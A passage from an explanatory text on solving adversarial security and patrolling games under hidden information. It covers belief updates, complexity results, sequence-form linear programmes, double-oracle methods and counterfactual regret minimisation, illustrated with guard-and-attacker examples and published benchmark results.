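The defender doesn't see the rewards either, because a sudden loss would reveal the state. A defender strategy therefore assigns probabilities to the actions in A₁ for every sequence of the defender's past actions and observations. The attacker's strategy can depend on everything that has happened.

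### Updating a belief

Let b(s) be the defender's belief that the state is s, and let π(a₂ | s) be the probability that the attacker chooses a₂ in state s. After playing a₁ and observing o, the defender's new belief is

```
b′(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a₂  b(s) · π(a₂ | s) · T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂)  /  Pr(o)
```

where Pr(o) is the sum of the numerator over all s′. This is Bayes' rule, but with the opponent's strategy inside it.

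Suppose that no attack is under way at dusk, and the attacker either starts one or waits. An alarm sounds with probability 0.5 during an attack and 0.1 otherwise, and tonight it stays silent. If attackers start with probability 0.4, the chance of an attack and silence is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the chance of no attack and silence is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The defender's belief that an attack is under way is then 0.20/0.74 = 0.27. If attackers start with probability 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.40/0.58 = 0.69. Only the attacker's strategy differs between the two cases, so the defender needs to assume a strategy to work out how likely an attack is.

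The belief can also rise after several quiet nights. Suppose an attack continues once it has begun, and an attacker who waited on the first night again has a 0.4 chance of starting on the second. Before listening on the second night, the defender puts the chance of an attack at 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.56. A second silence lowers this only to 0.42, still higher than the 0.27 after the first night.

A solver therefore has to find the beliefs and the best actions together, because each depends on the other. Suppose the defender inspects the building whenever the belief exceeds one half. Silence then leads to an inspection only if the defender expects attackers to start with probability above 0.64. If the defender expects a probability of 0.4, silence doesn't lead to an inspection, so an attacker has a reason to start more often. Starting more often would raise the defender's belief after silence,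 which could lead to an inspection.

If the real attacker behaves differently from the one in the solution, the defender's beliefs are wrong, but the guarantee still holds because the solver scores a defender strategy by its payoff against the attacker who does best against it. The defender can also follow the strategy without calculating a belief, by looking up what to do given past actions and observations.

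### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the attacker has known whether the alarm sounded. In this version only the defender hears it, and the attacker starts an attack on the first night with probability 0.4. After that night, the defender believes an attack is under way with probability 0.27 if the alarm was silent and 0.77 if it sounded. An attacker who started thinks the defender is equally likely to hold either belief, while one who waited thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the defender's belief is 0.27. To predict the attacker's next move, the defender has to consider what each kind of attacker thinks the defender believes. The attacker then has to consider that reasoning, and so on without end.

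Horák and Bošanský (2019) say in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* that *nested beliefs*, which are each side's beliefs about what the other believes, make the number of possibilities each side has to consider grow doubly exponentially. Suppose the defender chooses between two actions on each of ten nights, and an alarm either sounds or doesn't each night. The defender could then face 1,023 different alarm records when choosing, and there are 2¹⁰²³ plans that assign an action to every record.

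The regress disappears when the attacker has full information. An attacker who hears the alarm, sees the defender's past actions and knows its own strategy can do the defender's calculation and get the same 0.27. It also knows the true state, so the defender doesn't need to reason about the attacker's beliefs. A single probability distribution over states then describes the whole strategic situation, and the solver can treat different alarm records alike if they lead to the same belief. Seeing the state alone would not be enough, because an attacker who couldn't hear the alarm would still have to guess what the defender believed.

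### How much the all-seeing attacker costs

Few real attackers see this much. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Horák and Bošanský (2016) assume that the evader always knows where the pursuers are. They acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice, but they make the assumption because pursuers typically don't know what information is leaking out.

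In a zero-sum game, a defender who plans for an all-seeing attacker is guaranteed at least the computed payoff, whatever the attacker can see. Any plan open to an attacker who sees less is also open to the all-seeing attacker, who can ignore the extra information. The less-informed attacker therefore can't push the defender's payoff any lower.

The floor can be well below what the defender could get. In the earlier example of one guard and two targets worth 100 and 50, suppose the guard takes up a post at dusk and the attacker strikes at midnight, possibly after seeing where the guard is.

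| Defender's strategy | Loss if the attacker sees the post | Loss if the attacker knows only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the 100 target | 50 | 50 |
| Guard the 100 target with probability 2/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Randomising doesn't help against an attacker who can see the post, so the defender's best plan is to stay at the 100 target. If the attacker can't see the post, this plan loses 50 instead of the 33.3 that was possible. A worst-case strategy is robust against any type of attacker in the sense that its limit on the loss always holds, but other strategies may do better against a particular type. Wrongly assuming that the attacker can't see the post also adds 16.7 to the loss, because the defender loses 66.7 instead of 50.

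Models also differ in how much the worst-case attacker sees. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015), the attacker sees the guard's position at every turn and can wait forever for a good moment, while the defender doesn't see the attacker's actions. The attacker in *Regstar* (2021), a method for computing patrols, also learns which way the guard is going as soon as the guard leaves a place. Extra information like this can change the outcome. In a small pursuit example from 2016, Horák and Bošanský show that a pursuer who chooses at random among three places catches the evader in the first round with probability 1/3 if both move at once. If the evader sees each move before replying, the pursuer never catches it.

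The guarantee fails when the two sides' payoffs are not opposed. Suppose a van leaves cash at one of two depots each night, chosen at random. The defender has one guard and doesn't know which depot has the cash. If a thief steals the cash, the thief gains 10 and the defender, who is insured, loses 1. If the thief instead sabotages a power station, the thief gains 6 and the defender loses 100. If the guard is at the thief's target, neither side gains or loses anything. The thief knows the probability that the guard is at each site.

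If the thief can see where the cash is, the defender's best commitment is to guard each depot with probability 5/11 and the power station with probability 1/11. The thief then expects 5.45 from either robbing the depot with the cash or attacking the power station. Ties are broken in the defender's favor, so the thief robs the depot and the defender loses 0.55 on average. If the defender keeps this strategy against a thief who can't see where the cash is, that thief expects only 2.73 from a depot, so he or she attacks the power station and the defender loses 90.9 on average. In a zero-sum game, the defender could not lose more to the thief with less information.

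### Neighbouring models

If the attacker has only one possible action, the one-sided game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker facing hidden states. The belief update then needs only the known transition probabilities. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) study an intermediate case in which an adversary chooses once, at the start, which of several POMDPs the decision-maker will face. They prove that this is a special case of a one-sided game by adding an opening move in which the attacker picks the starting state, and dividing all later rewards by γ to offset the extra step's discount.

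In Horák and Bošanský's 2019 model, both sides can lack information without creating nested beliefs. Each player has a private state, such as a position, but any signal about that state is public, so each side can compute what the other believes. They tested the model on a patrolling game whose attacker has only imprecise information about the guard's position. Requiring signals to be public is a strong restriction, because it rules out an alarm that only the defender hears.

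In a general two-sided game, each player may receive private signals, and neither can reconstruct the other's belief.

| Model | What the defender knows | What the attacker knows | What sums up the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | Own actions and observations | (no attacker) | One belief |
| One-sided POSG | Own actions and observations | Everything except the defender's current action | One belief |
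| Game with public observations | Own state and actions, public signals | Own state and actions, public signals | One belief for each side |
| General two-sided game | Own actions and private observations | Own actions and private observations | A joint distribution over both sides' histories |

### What is provably hard

Hidden information makes some of these problems hard and others impossible to solve exactly, depending on how long the game lasts and how it adds up rewards. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. It contains NP, and most computer scientists doubt that any PSPACE-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

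Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) cover the single-agent case in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) cover turn-based games in which either side may lack information. They ask whether one player can guarantee an expected reward above a given threshold.

| Exact problem | Result | Source |
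|---|---|---|
| Find a policy within a constant factor of the best for a POMDP, with as many steps as states | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE | Lusena and colleagues |
| Threshold on total reward over a fixed number of steps, hidden information | PSPACE-hard, but decidable | Latha and colleagues |
| Threshold on undiscounted total reward or long-run average, unlimited steps, hidden information | Undecidable | Latha and colleagues |
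| Strict threshold on discounted reward, unlimited steps, hidden information | Undecidable | Latha and colleagues |
| Threshold on discounted reward, unlimited steps, both sides see the state | In both NP and coNP | Latha and colleagues |

The single-agent result also applies to one-sided games, because a POMDP is a one-sided game whose attacker has only one action. The result concerns guarantees over all instances, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many of them.

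In the discounted case, an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as desired. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, everything after step 104 adds less than 0.1 in total, so solving a 104-step game gives the value to within 0.1. Longer games give closer approximations. If the value differs from the threshold, some finite game will eventually show whether it is above or below. But if the two are exactly equal, no approximation will show this, and no algorithm can recognise all such cases. This is a good reason for solvers to aim at a stated accuracy rather than an exact answer.

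Patrolling games can be hard to solve even when the defender has nothing to infer. A guard who returned to every target before an attack there could finish would prevent all damage. *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete* (Ho and Ouaknine, 2014) proves that deciding whether such a route exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even for a single drone. Earlier work had claimed that the single-drone case was only NP-complete. The extra difficulty comes from having to visit the targets repeatedly, since the version in which each target needs just one visit is NP-complete. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) lists the related result that deciding whether some strategy keeps expected damage to at most ε is NP-hard when ε is no more than 1/(2n), where n is the number of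 places on the map.

### When neither side sees everything

For general two-sided games, even splitting the problem into steps is difficult. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) explains why with the game of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, and then player 2 picks. Player 1 wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 1 has chosen at random, both of player 2's choices have an expected value of 0, so a solver that considers only the last step may have player 2 always pick heads. That is optimal for the last step, but player 1 could then switch to heads and win every time.

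The solver therefore has to keep track of how the players might have arrived at a given step. It does this with an *occupancy state*, a joint probability distribution over both sides' private histories. If only the defender hears the alarm and attackers start with probability 0.4, the occupancy state after one night is

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack started | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attacker waited | 0.06 | 0.54 |

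The defender knows the column and the attacker knows the row. Neither can compute the whole table during play without knowing the other's strategy, but a solver that plans for both sides in advance can compute it.

Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that the game's value is concave in this table's column totals when the proportions within each column stay fixed, and convex in the row totals when the proportions within each row stay fixed. Fixing the proportions within each column keeps the defender's beliefs at 0.77 and 0.27. Against any given attacker strategy, the defender can choose the best reply for each column separately, so the defender's payoff is an average weighted by the column totals and is therefore linear in them. The attacker picks the strategy that minimizes this payoff,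 and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. The same argument with the players' roles swapped proves convexity in the row totals.

This wasn't enough for an algorithm, because a solver can only examine finitely many sets of proportions, and the result doesn't connect one set to another. Their proof also treated past strategies as public, which is a strange assumption for opponents who want to deceive each other. Delage and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that the value of each step still equals the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next occupancy state. They also proved that the value changes by at most

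```
½ · h · (r_max − r_min) · d
```

between two occupancy states at distance d, where d adds up the absolute differences between their probabilities, h is the number of steps left (for γ = 1), and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. With three steps left, rewards between −1 and 1 and d = 0.1, the value can change by at most 0.3. The formula makes sense because the two distributions disagree on a share d/2 of cases, and in each of those the remaining rewards can differ by at most h(r_max − r_min).

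With this limit, a solver can extend bounds from the occupancy states it has visited to all others. Delage and colleagues used it to adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an algorithm that tightens upper and lower bounds on the value, and proved that their version approximates the value to within any chosen error in finite time. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) had used a similar approach two years earlier.

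Finite time can still be very long, because the proof's limit on rounds depends on how many small regions are needed to cover the space of occupancy states. Delage and colleagues tested games with two to four states, aiming for an error of 1% of the largest possible payoff range. On a three-step game called Competitive Tiger, a linear programme over the whole game tree took 48 seconds and CFR+, an iterative game solver, took 30 minutes. HSVI still had an error of 3.8% after an hour. HSVI did better than the other two only on games too large for them.

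Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) objected in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* that earlier methods plan with an occupancy state that neither player can observe, and therefore need extra bookkeeping to recover strategies that the players can follow. In their reformulation, each player tracks all the occupancy states that are consistent with its own past strategy, whatever the opponent has done. They proved that the reformulated game has the same value and equilibria as the original.

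They also prove an upper limit on the *exploitability* of the strategy their algorithm finds, meaning how far its payoff against a best-responding opponent falls short of the optimum. For ten steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 121δ, where δ is the largest distance between a distribution that could arise in play and the nearest one the algorithm has sampled. Total payoffs in such a game span only about 13, so the limit is useless unless δ is below 0.11, and guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 requires δ below 0.001.

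In practice the algorithm did much better than this suggests. On all five games tested with a horizon of 7, at least one of its three variants reached an exploitability of 0.04 or less. The HSVI solver of Delage and colleagues hit its two-hour limit on all five, and CFR+ ran out of memory on four. But the variant that did best overall discards some of its stored information to save time, which weakens the guarantee. Results were also erratic on pursuit games. On the smallest one, with a horizon of 4, the three variants ended with exploitabilities of 37, 48 and 1. At a horizon of 10, even measuring the exploitability took longer than the time allowed.

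## Solving games of fixed length

If a game ends after a known number of moves, a solver can represent every way it could unfold as a *game tree*. Each node is a situation, each branch is a move, and each end point, or *leaf*, has a payoff. A few extra turns can make the tree too big for a computer's memory, so the most important property of a method is how much of the tree it has to store.

### A night with two shifts

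Suppose one guard protects a vault worth 100 and a shop worth 50. The night has two shifts, and the guard picks a post for each. Robbing the shop takes one shift, and breaking into the vault takes both. At dusk, without seeing the guard, the attacker decides to break into the vault, rob the shop in the early shift, or rob it in the late shift. If the guard is at the target at any time during the attack, the attack fails and nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses it.

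| Guard's posts | Vault break-in | Early shop robbery | Late shop robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, then vault | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Vault, then shop | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Shop, then vault | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Shop, then shop | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The tree for this game has 15 nodes, nine of them leaves. It branches first on the guard's first post and then on the attacker's plan. The attacker has two nodes, one for each place the guard might be, and can't tell which one the game has reached. Nodes that the player to move can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the player has to choose each action with the same probability at all of them.

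The guard has the same problem in the late shift. A guard who spent a quiet first shift at the vault can be sure that the attacker is waiting to rob the shop, because any other plan would already have failed or succeeded. But a guard who spent a quiet first shift at the shop can't tell whether the attacker is inside the vault or waiting to rob the shop. That information set has two nodes, and the guard's belief is a probability for each.

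### The sequence form

The linear programming method that worked for the one-shot game doesn't work here if we describe the guard's strategy in the obvious way, with a probability for each move at each information set. Let p be the probability of starting at the shop and q the probability of staying there. The expected loss from a vault break-in is then 100pq, and a linear programme can't contain the product of two unknowns.

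Another way is to assign a probability to each complete plan, as in the one-shot programmes. This makes the losses linear, but the number of plans grows very quickly. The defender with two choices and an alarm on each of ten nights has 2¹⁰²³ plans.

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a third description that avoids both problems. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, calls it the *sequence form*. Its variables are the probabilities of sequences of one player's own moves. Let r(SV) be the probability that the guard starts at the shop and then moves to the vault, assuming the attacker does nothing that ends the game first. The product pq becomes the single variable r(SS). The guard's programme is

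```
minimise    v
subject to  r(V) + r(S) = 1
            r(VV) + r(VS) = r(V)
            r(SV) + r(SS) = r(S)
            100·r(SS) ≤ v                 (vault break-in)
            50·r(V) ≤ v                   (early shop robbery)
            50·(r(VV) + r(SV)) ≤ v        (late shop robbery)
            all r ≥ 0
```

The three equations make the probabilities of longer sequences add up to the probability of the shorter sequence they extend. The optimum is v = 20, with r(VS) = 0.4, r(SV) = 0.4 and r(SS) = 0.2. Dividing each longer sequence's probability by that of the shorter one gives the guard's instructions. A guard who starts at the vault (probability 0.4) always goes to the shop next, and one who starts at the shop moves to the vault with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

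The attacker's programme gives probability 0.2 to the vault and 0.4 to each kind of shop robbery. After a quiet first shift at the shop, the guard's belief that someone is in the vault is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The expected loss is 50 × 2/3 = 33.3 from moving to the vault and 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 from staying, so the guard is willing to mix.

If the attacker makes more than one decision, the programme needs a variable for each of the attacker's information sets. Suppose an attacker who waits sees the guard's first post and then either robs the shop or goes home. Let v_V and v_S stand for what the attacker can still gain after seeing the guard at the vault or the shop. The constraint for a late robbery becomes

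```
v_V + v_S ≤ v,    v_V ≥ 50·r(VV),    v_S ≥ 50·r(SV),    v_V, v_S ≥ 0
```

The two amounts are added, not averaged, because the r values already include the probability of each first post. The game's value is still 20 because this attacker loses nothing if a robbery fails, and so never has a reason to go home.

In general the programme has one variable for each of the defender's sequences and each of the attacker's information sets, and one constraint for each of the defender's information sets and each of the attacker's sequences. All of these grow in proportion to the tree. The ten-night defender with the alarm needs 699,051 sequences instead of 2¹⁰²³ plans. Each extra night multiplies the number of sequences by four, so twenty nights need about 7 × 10¹¹. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and the sequence form avoids this, but the tree still grows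 exponentially with the length of the game.

The equations also rely on the guard remembering the first post, which game theorists call *perfect recall*. A team of guards may not have it. Two guards who hear different alarms and can't talk to each other act like one player who keeps forgetting half of what it heard. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such teams in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. Finding an equilibrium for them is NP-hard even relative to the size of the tree. The paper converts the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall. Because the new game can be exponentially larger, the paper also gives a compact way to represent the players' strategies in it. The size of this representation is at most about the original number of nodes times (b + 1)^(k+1), where b is the largest number of moves at any node and k measures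 how much information the team members don't share. The method is therefore fast if the guards know almost the same things.

### Strategy generation step by step

Most equilibria use few of the available strategies. *Strategy generation*, also called the double-oracle method, tries to find those few without listing the rest:

1. Pick a small set of strategies for each side. The game with only these strategies is the *restricted game*.
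2. Solve the restricted game with a linear programme.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's current strategy, searching all the strategies in the full game.
4. If neither best response improves on the restricted game's value, stop. Otherwise add the best responses and return to step 2.

Step 3 also bounds the value of the full game. The attacker's best response gives the most the guard can lose with its current strategy, which is an upper bound. The guard's best response gives the least the guard can lose against the attacker's current strategy, which is a lower bound. The solver keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far.

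This is how the method solves the two-shift game when it starts with one route and one plan:

| Round | Guard's routes | Attacker's plans | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VS | vault | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | VS | vault, early | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | VS, SV | vault, early | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | VS, SV | vault, early, late | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | VS, SV, SS | vault, early, late | 20 | 20 | 20 |

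In round 4 the guard splits evenly between the two routes, and the attacker splits evenly between the two shop robberies. Since the attacker isn't targeting the vault, the guard could stay at the shop all night and lose nothing. This keeps the lower bound at 0, and the solver adds that route, SS. The bounds meet in round 5 without the solver ever adding the route VV, which would lose 40 against this attacker.

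The restricted value rises and falls, so it is a poor measure of progress. The gap between the bounds never widens, and a user who can accept a gap of 25 could stop at round 4.

The method always ends, because in the worst case it adds every strategy and solves the full game. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, describe estimating the expected number of rounds as an open problem, even for one-shot games.

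### Adding sequences to the tree

A complete strategy for a long game is huge, and a solver may have to add exponentially many of them. Bošanský and colleagues therefore add sequences of moves instead. They solve the restricted game, a pruned tree, with the sequence-form programme, and search the full tree for best responses, skipping branches that can't affect the result.

Pruning can make the restricted game stop before the full game ends, so the solver has to assign a payoff at that point. Suppose the restricted game allows the guard to start at the shop and allows all the attacker's plans, but doesn't yet contain any second-shift moves for the guard. It then stops in the middle of a vault break-in. Bošanský and colleagues give each player a default move at every information set, and set the payoff to what results when the player follows the defaults and the opponent plays a best response.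 If the guard's default is to stay put, the guard loses 100 from the unfinished break-in. This is pessimistic for the guard, so the solver can improve the guard's result by adding the move to the vault in the next round.

Entering 0 would make starting at the shop seem to stop every attack. The best-response search reuses the stored payoffs, so it would find no improvement for either side. The solver would then stop and report a value of 0, although the true value is 20.

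The algorithm was tested on a search game modelled on border patrol. An evader tries to cross a small network while two patrol units, each confined to its own area, try to catch it by landing on the same spot. Neither side sees the other, but the evader leaves tracks that a patrol may find later. In some versions, the evader can spend two turns on a move to hide its tracks. The games last three to seven turns, and their game trees have up to about 10¹¹ nodes because one turn can have around 50 combinations of moves.

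On the most densely connected of three networks, with six turns and hidden tracks allowed, the full sequence-form programme took almost 100 seconds and every version of the double-oracle algorithm took under 3. With seven turns, the full programme ran out of memory at 10 GB, while the fastest double-oracle version finished in under 5 seconds. On the network that was hardest for the double-oracle algorithm, it took 21 seconds, compared with 352 for the full programme, and used 692 of the defender's 273,099 sequences, about 0.25%.

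The advantage was smaller in poker, where an equilibrium uses more sequences. On one simplified poker game, the full programme took 278 seconds and the fastest double-oracle version took 183. When the researchers allowed more bet sizes, the full programme was usually faster until it ran out of memory. They suspect that the algorithm suits long games with few options per turn better than short games with many, because one best response then adds several useful moves at once. This is encouraging for patrols, but a search game with two units and seven turns is much smaller than a city patrol problem.

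### Attackers who choose a route

After the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, the city's police began setting up checkpoints on its roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this as a zero-sum game in which the defender places checkpoints on streets and the attacker picks a route from a landing point to a target. The attack fails if the route crosses a checkpoint. Neither side sees the other's choice, so the game can be written as a single payoff table. With five checkpoints and 20 intersections, each joined to every other, the table covers about 2 billion placements and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes.

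Coverage probabilities worked well for airports but are little help here. RANGER, an earlier method, gives each street a coverage probability and adds these up along a route to estimate the chance of catching the attacker. Jain and colleagues show how this goes wrong with an example in which the defender has two checkpoints. Three parallel roads lead from the start to target 1, worth 1, and one more road leads from there to target 2, worth 2.

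RANGER covers each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5, so it estimates a 4/5 probability of catching an attacker on the way to target 2. The estimated loss is 0.4 at either target. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on one of the parallel roads, and RANGER double-counts any route that crosses both. The attacker can reach target 2 with probability at least 4/15, so the defender's expected loss is at least 8/15, or 0.53. (The paper gives 0.8 for this example, but its general formula gives 8/15.) The optimal loss is 4/9, or 0.44. The error grows without limit as target 2 becomes more valuable. On a 45-intersection map of Mumbai, RANGER gave a suboptimal answer in 90% of trials.

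RUGGED, Jain and colleagues' algorithm, applies strategy generation to the exact game. Both best-response problems are NP-hard. The defender must choose the streets that block the most valuable mix of routes, which is a version of the set-cover problem. The attacker needs the route with the lowest chance of meeting a checkpoint, and a shortest-path algorithm can't find it by adding up the risks of the streets, for the same reason that RANGER fails. RUGGED solves each problem as a mixed-integer programme, which took far longer per round than solving the linear programme for the restricted game.

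The bounds allow RUGGED to stop early. On an artificial network with 50 intersections, it needed 310 rounds to reach the optimum but only about 210 to reduce the gap between the bounds to 1% of the largest payoff.

In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe later introduced SNARES, which reduces the number of hard problems to solve. It first uses a fast heuristic to look for a better response, and solves the exact problem only if the heuristic finds none. For the defender, the heuristic picks streets one at a time, choosing whichever blocks the most remaining value. Because an extra checkpoint never adds more when others are already in place, the resulting placement is guaranteed to prevent at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the loss that the best placement could prevent. For the attacker, SNARES uses a shortest-path search that tracks which placements a route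 has already met, to avoid double counting.

SNARES also builds a useful set of starting strategies by finding the smallest set of streets that separates the start from the most valuable target, sampling placements from it, and adding a short route around each one. On random maps with 50 intersections, RUGGED took 330 seconds. Adding random placements at the start raised this to 435 seconds, while the SNARES starting set reduced it to 77. Using the better responses without this starting set reduced it to 4.5 seconds.

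These are the times on maps of southern Mumbai:

| Intersections | Checkpoints | RUGGED (seconds) | SNARES (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 33 | 8 |
| 129 | 4 | 3,140 | 21 |
| 252 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| 252 | 2 | 626 | 5 |
| 252 | 3 | 2,014 | 16 |
| 252 | 4 | 34,345 | 31 |

The RUGGED times are the ones published in 2011, and the two papers used different computers, so the ratios are only rough, but a difference in hardware can't explain a factor of more than 1,000. SNARES also solved the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, about two hours for five, and just over two minutes for ten, so more checkpoints don't always make the problem harder.

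In both models the attacker commits to a complete route at the start, but real intruders, especially in computer networks, can change course after a failure. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to break security controls one by one and whose payoff shrinks with the time taken. In one example, the attacker can choose a slow control that always breaks after 2.5 units of time, or a quick one that takes 1 unit and opens up 20 further controls, each of which takes 0.1 units to try and breaks with probability 0.1. The slow control is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.082 to the attacker. Breaking the quick one and then trying the other 20 in turn is worth 0.177, even though no single route through them is attractive.

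Listing every combination of successes and failures takes exponential time. Tan and colleagues prove that on networks built by joining parts end to end or side by side, the attacker can respond optimally by scoring each available control and always trying the one with the highest score. The scores take polynomial time to compute. The defender can then plan against an exact best response, which strategy generation and similar methods need.

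### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Linear programmes need a lot of memory, so solvers for very large games often use a learning method instead. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione introduced in 2007, repeatedly plays the game against itself and adjusts the strategy at each information set. The *regret* for a move is how much better the player would have done, in total over all rounds so far, by always making that move at that point.

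For example, the guard has spent a quiet first shift at the shop and can now move to the vault or stay. In the first round everyone chooses uniformly at random, so each of the attacker's plans has probability 1/3. CFR weights each node by the probability that the *other* players' choices lead to it, as if the guard had gone there on purpose. The guard's weighted loss is 1/3 × 50 = 16.7 for moving, 1/3 × 100 = 33.3 for staying, and 25 for the current even mix. The regret is +8.3 for moving and −8.3 for staying. In the next round, the guard plays each move in proportion to its positive regret, and so always moves to the vault. The attacker then has a reason to rob the shop late, and the regrets shift again.

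The strategies in individual rounds may keep swinging back and forth, but in a zero-sum game with perfect recall their average converges to an equilibrium. For a player with n information sets, at most k moves at each, and payoffs spanning a range Δ, the average regret after T rounds is at most

```
Δ · n · √k / √T
```

If both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. The guard in the two-shift game has n = 3, k = 2 and Δ = 100, so the limit on its average regret falls below 1 only after 180,000 rounds. CFR usually does much better than this limit, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

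The search-game experiments by Bošanský and colleagues follow this pattern. On one instance, with a value of −0.333, CFR had a gap of 0.066 after 200 seconds and 0.016 after an hour. The time rose by a factor of 18 and the gap fell by a factor of 4.2, or about √18. At this rate, reaching a gap of 0.001 would take about ten days. The double-oracle algorithm found the exact solution in the same test. But CFR was ahead at first in one poker game with many bet sizes, so a user who needs only a rough answer may prefer it. Newer variants such as CFR+ usually converge faster in practice.

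Each round of CFR takes time proportional to the size of the players' strategies, as Carminati and colleagues note, and the memory requirement is similar. CFR stores a regret and a running average for every move at every information set. It can't leave out unpromising moves in advance, because the guarantee adds up the regrets over all of them. For the ten-night defender with an alarm, the table holds about 1.4 million numbers, which is trivial to store. For twenty nights, it takes about 12 terabytes at eight bytes per number. Sampling parts of the tree makes each round faster but doesn't shrink the table. Neural versions replace the table with a learned function.

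### Committing to a strategy in a sequential game

In a zero-sum game, the sequence-form programme also finds the defender's best commitment. If the game isn't zero-sum, the defender needs a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is harder to find in a sequential game than in a single payoff table.

A one-shot game with many attacker types can be written as a game tree with only three levels. Chance picks the attacker's type, the defender places the guards without learning it, and the attacker, who knows the type, picks a target. Finding the defender's best commitment against many types is NP-hard, so finding it in a game tree is NP-hard too. Letchford and Conitzer showed in 2010 that the problem stays NP-hard even when both sides see every earlier move, as long as the game contains chance events. Games where both sides see every earlier move and there are no chance events can be solved in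 polynomial time.

The standard exact method, by Bošanský and Čermák (2015), combines the sequence form with the idea behind DOBSS, the solver for the Los Angeles airport. Each of the defender's sequences has a probability, and each of the attacker's has a binary variable, because once the defender has committed, the attacker always has a best response that doesn't randomise. Another variable for each leaf gives the probability that the two strategies lead there, which avoids multiplying the defender's variables by the attacker's. Constraints with a large constant force the attacker's chosen moves to be best responses at every information set that matters. The number of binary variables grows with the attacker's part of the tree, so long games become hard to solve.

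Čermák and colleagues took another approach in 2016. They first solve an easier problem, in which the defender can also send the attacker signals recommending moves, and the attacker has no reason to disobey. One linear programme solves this problem, and the solution's value is an upper limit on what the defender can get without signals. If the signals never make the attacker randomise, the solution is already a Stackelberg equilibrium. Otherwise, the solver picks an information set where the attacker randomises, tries forcing a single move there, and repeats.

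Strategy generation doesn't carry over directly to games that aren't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the payoff of the defender's best response to the current attacker strategy is an upper bound on what the defender can achieve. This bound doesn't hold in other games, because a commitment is valuable partly for how it changes the attacker's behavior. In the two-by-two game by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, the action that raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5 is never a best response, so strategy generation would never add it.

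Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld published an incremental algorithm for sequential Stackelberg games in 2018. They found that applying strategy generation directly tends to build almost the whole game before it can stop safely. Their faster version uses heuristics to build less of the game, but does not guarantee an exact answer.

### Why an endless game cannot simply be cut short

Many patrols have no fixed end. A discounted game gives later rewards less weight, so it can be approximated by solving only the first N stages. If the largest and smallest possible total payoffs are 100 apart and the discount factor is γ, the stages after N can change the total by at most 100γᴺ. To bring this down to 1, N has to be at least ln(100)/−ln(γ).

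| Discount factor γ | Stages needed to leave at most 1 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | about 90 |
| 0.99 | about 458 |

Ninety stages are far too many for a game tree, because even a guard with only two posts and no alarm has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sequences over 90 nights. The border-patrol games above had at most seven turns. At γ = 0.95, up to 70 of the 100 is still undecided after seven stages.

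A smaller discount factor makes the tree manageable but changes the problem. With γ = 0.5, anything after the seventh night counts for less than 1% of the total, so we can learn almost nothing from the solution about a patient attacker.

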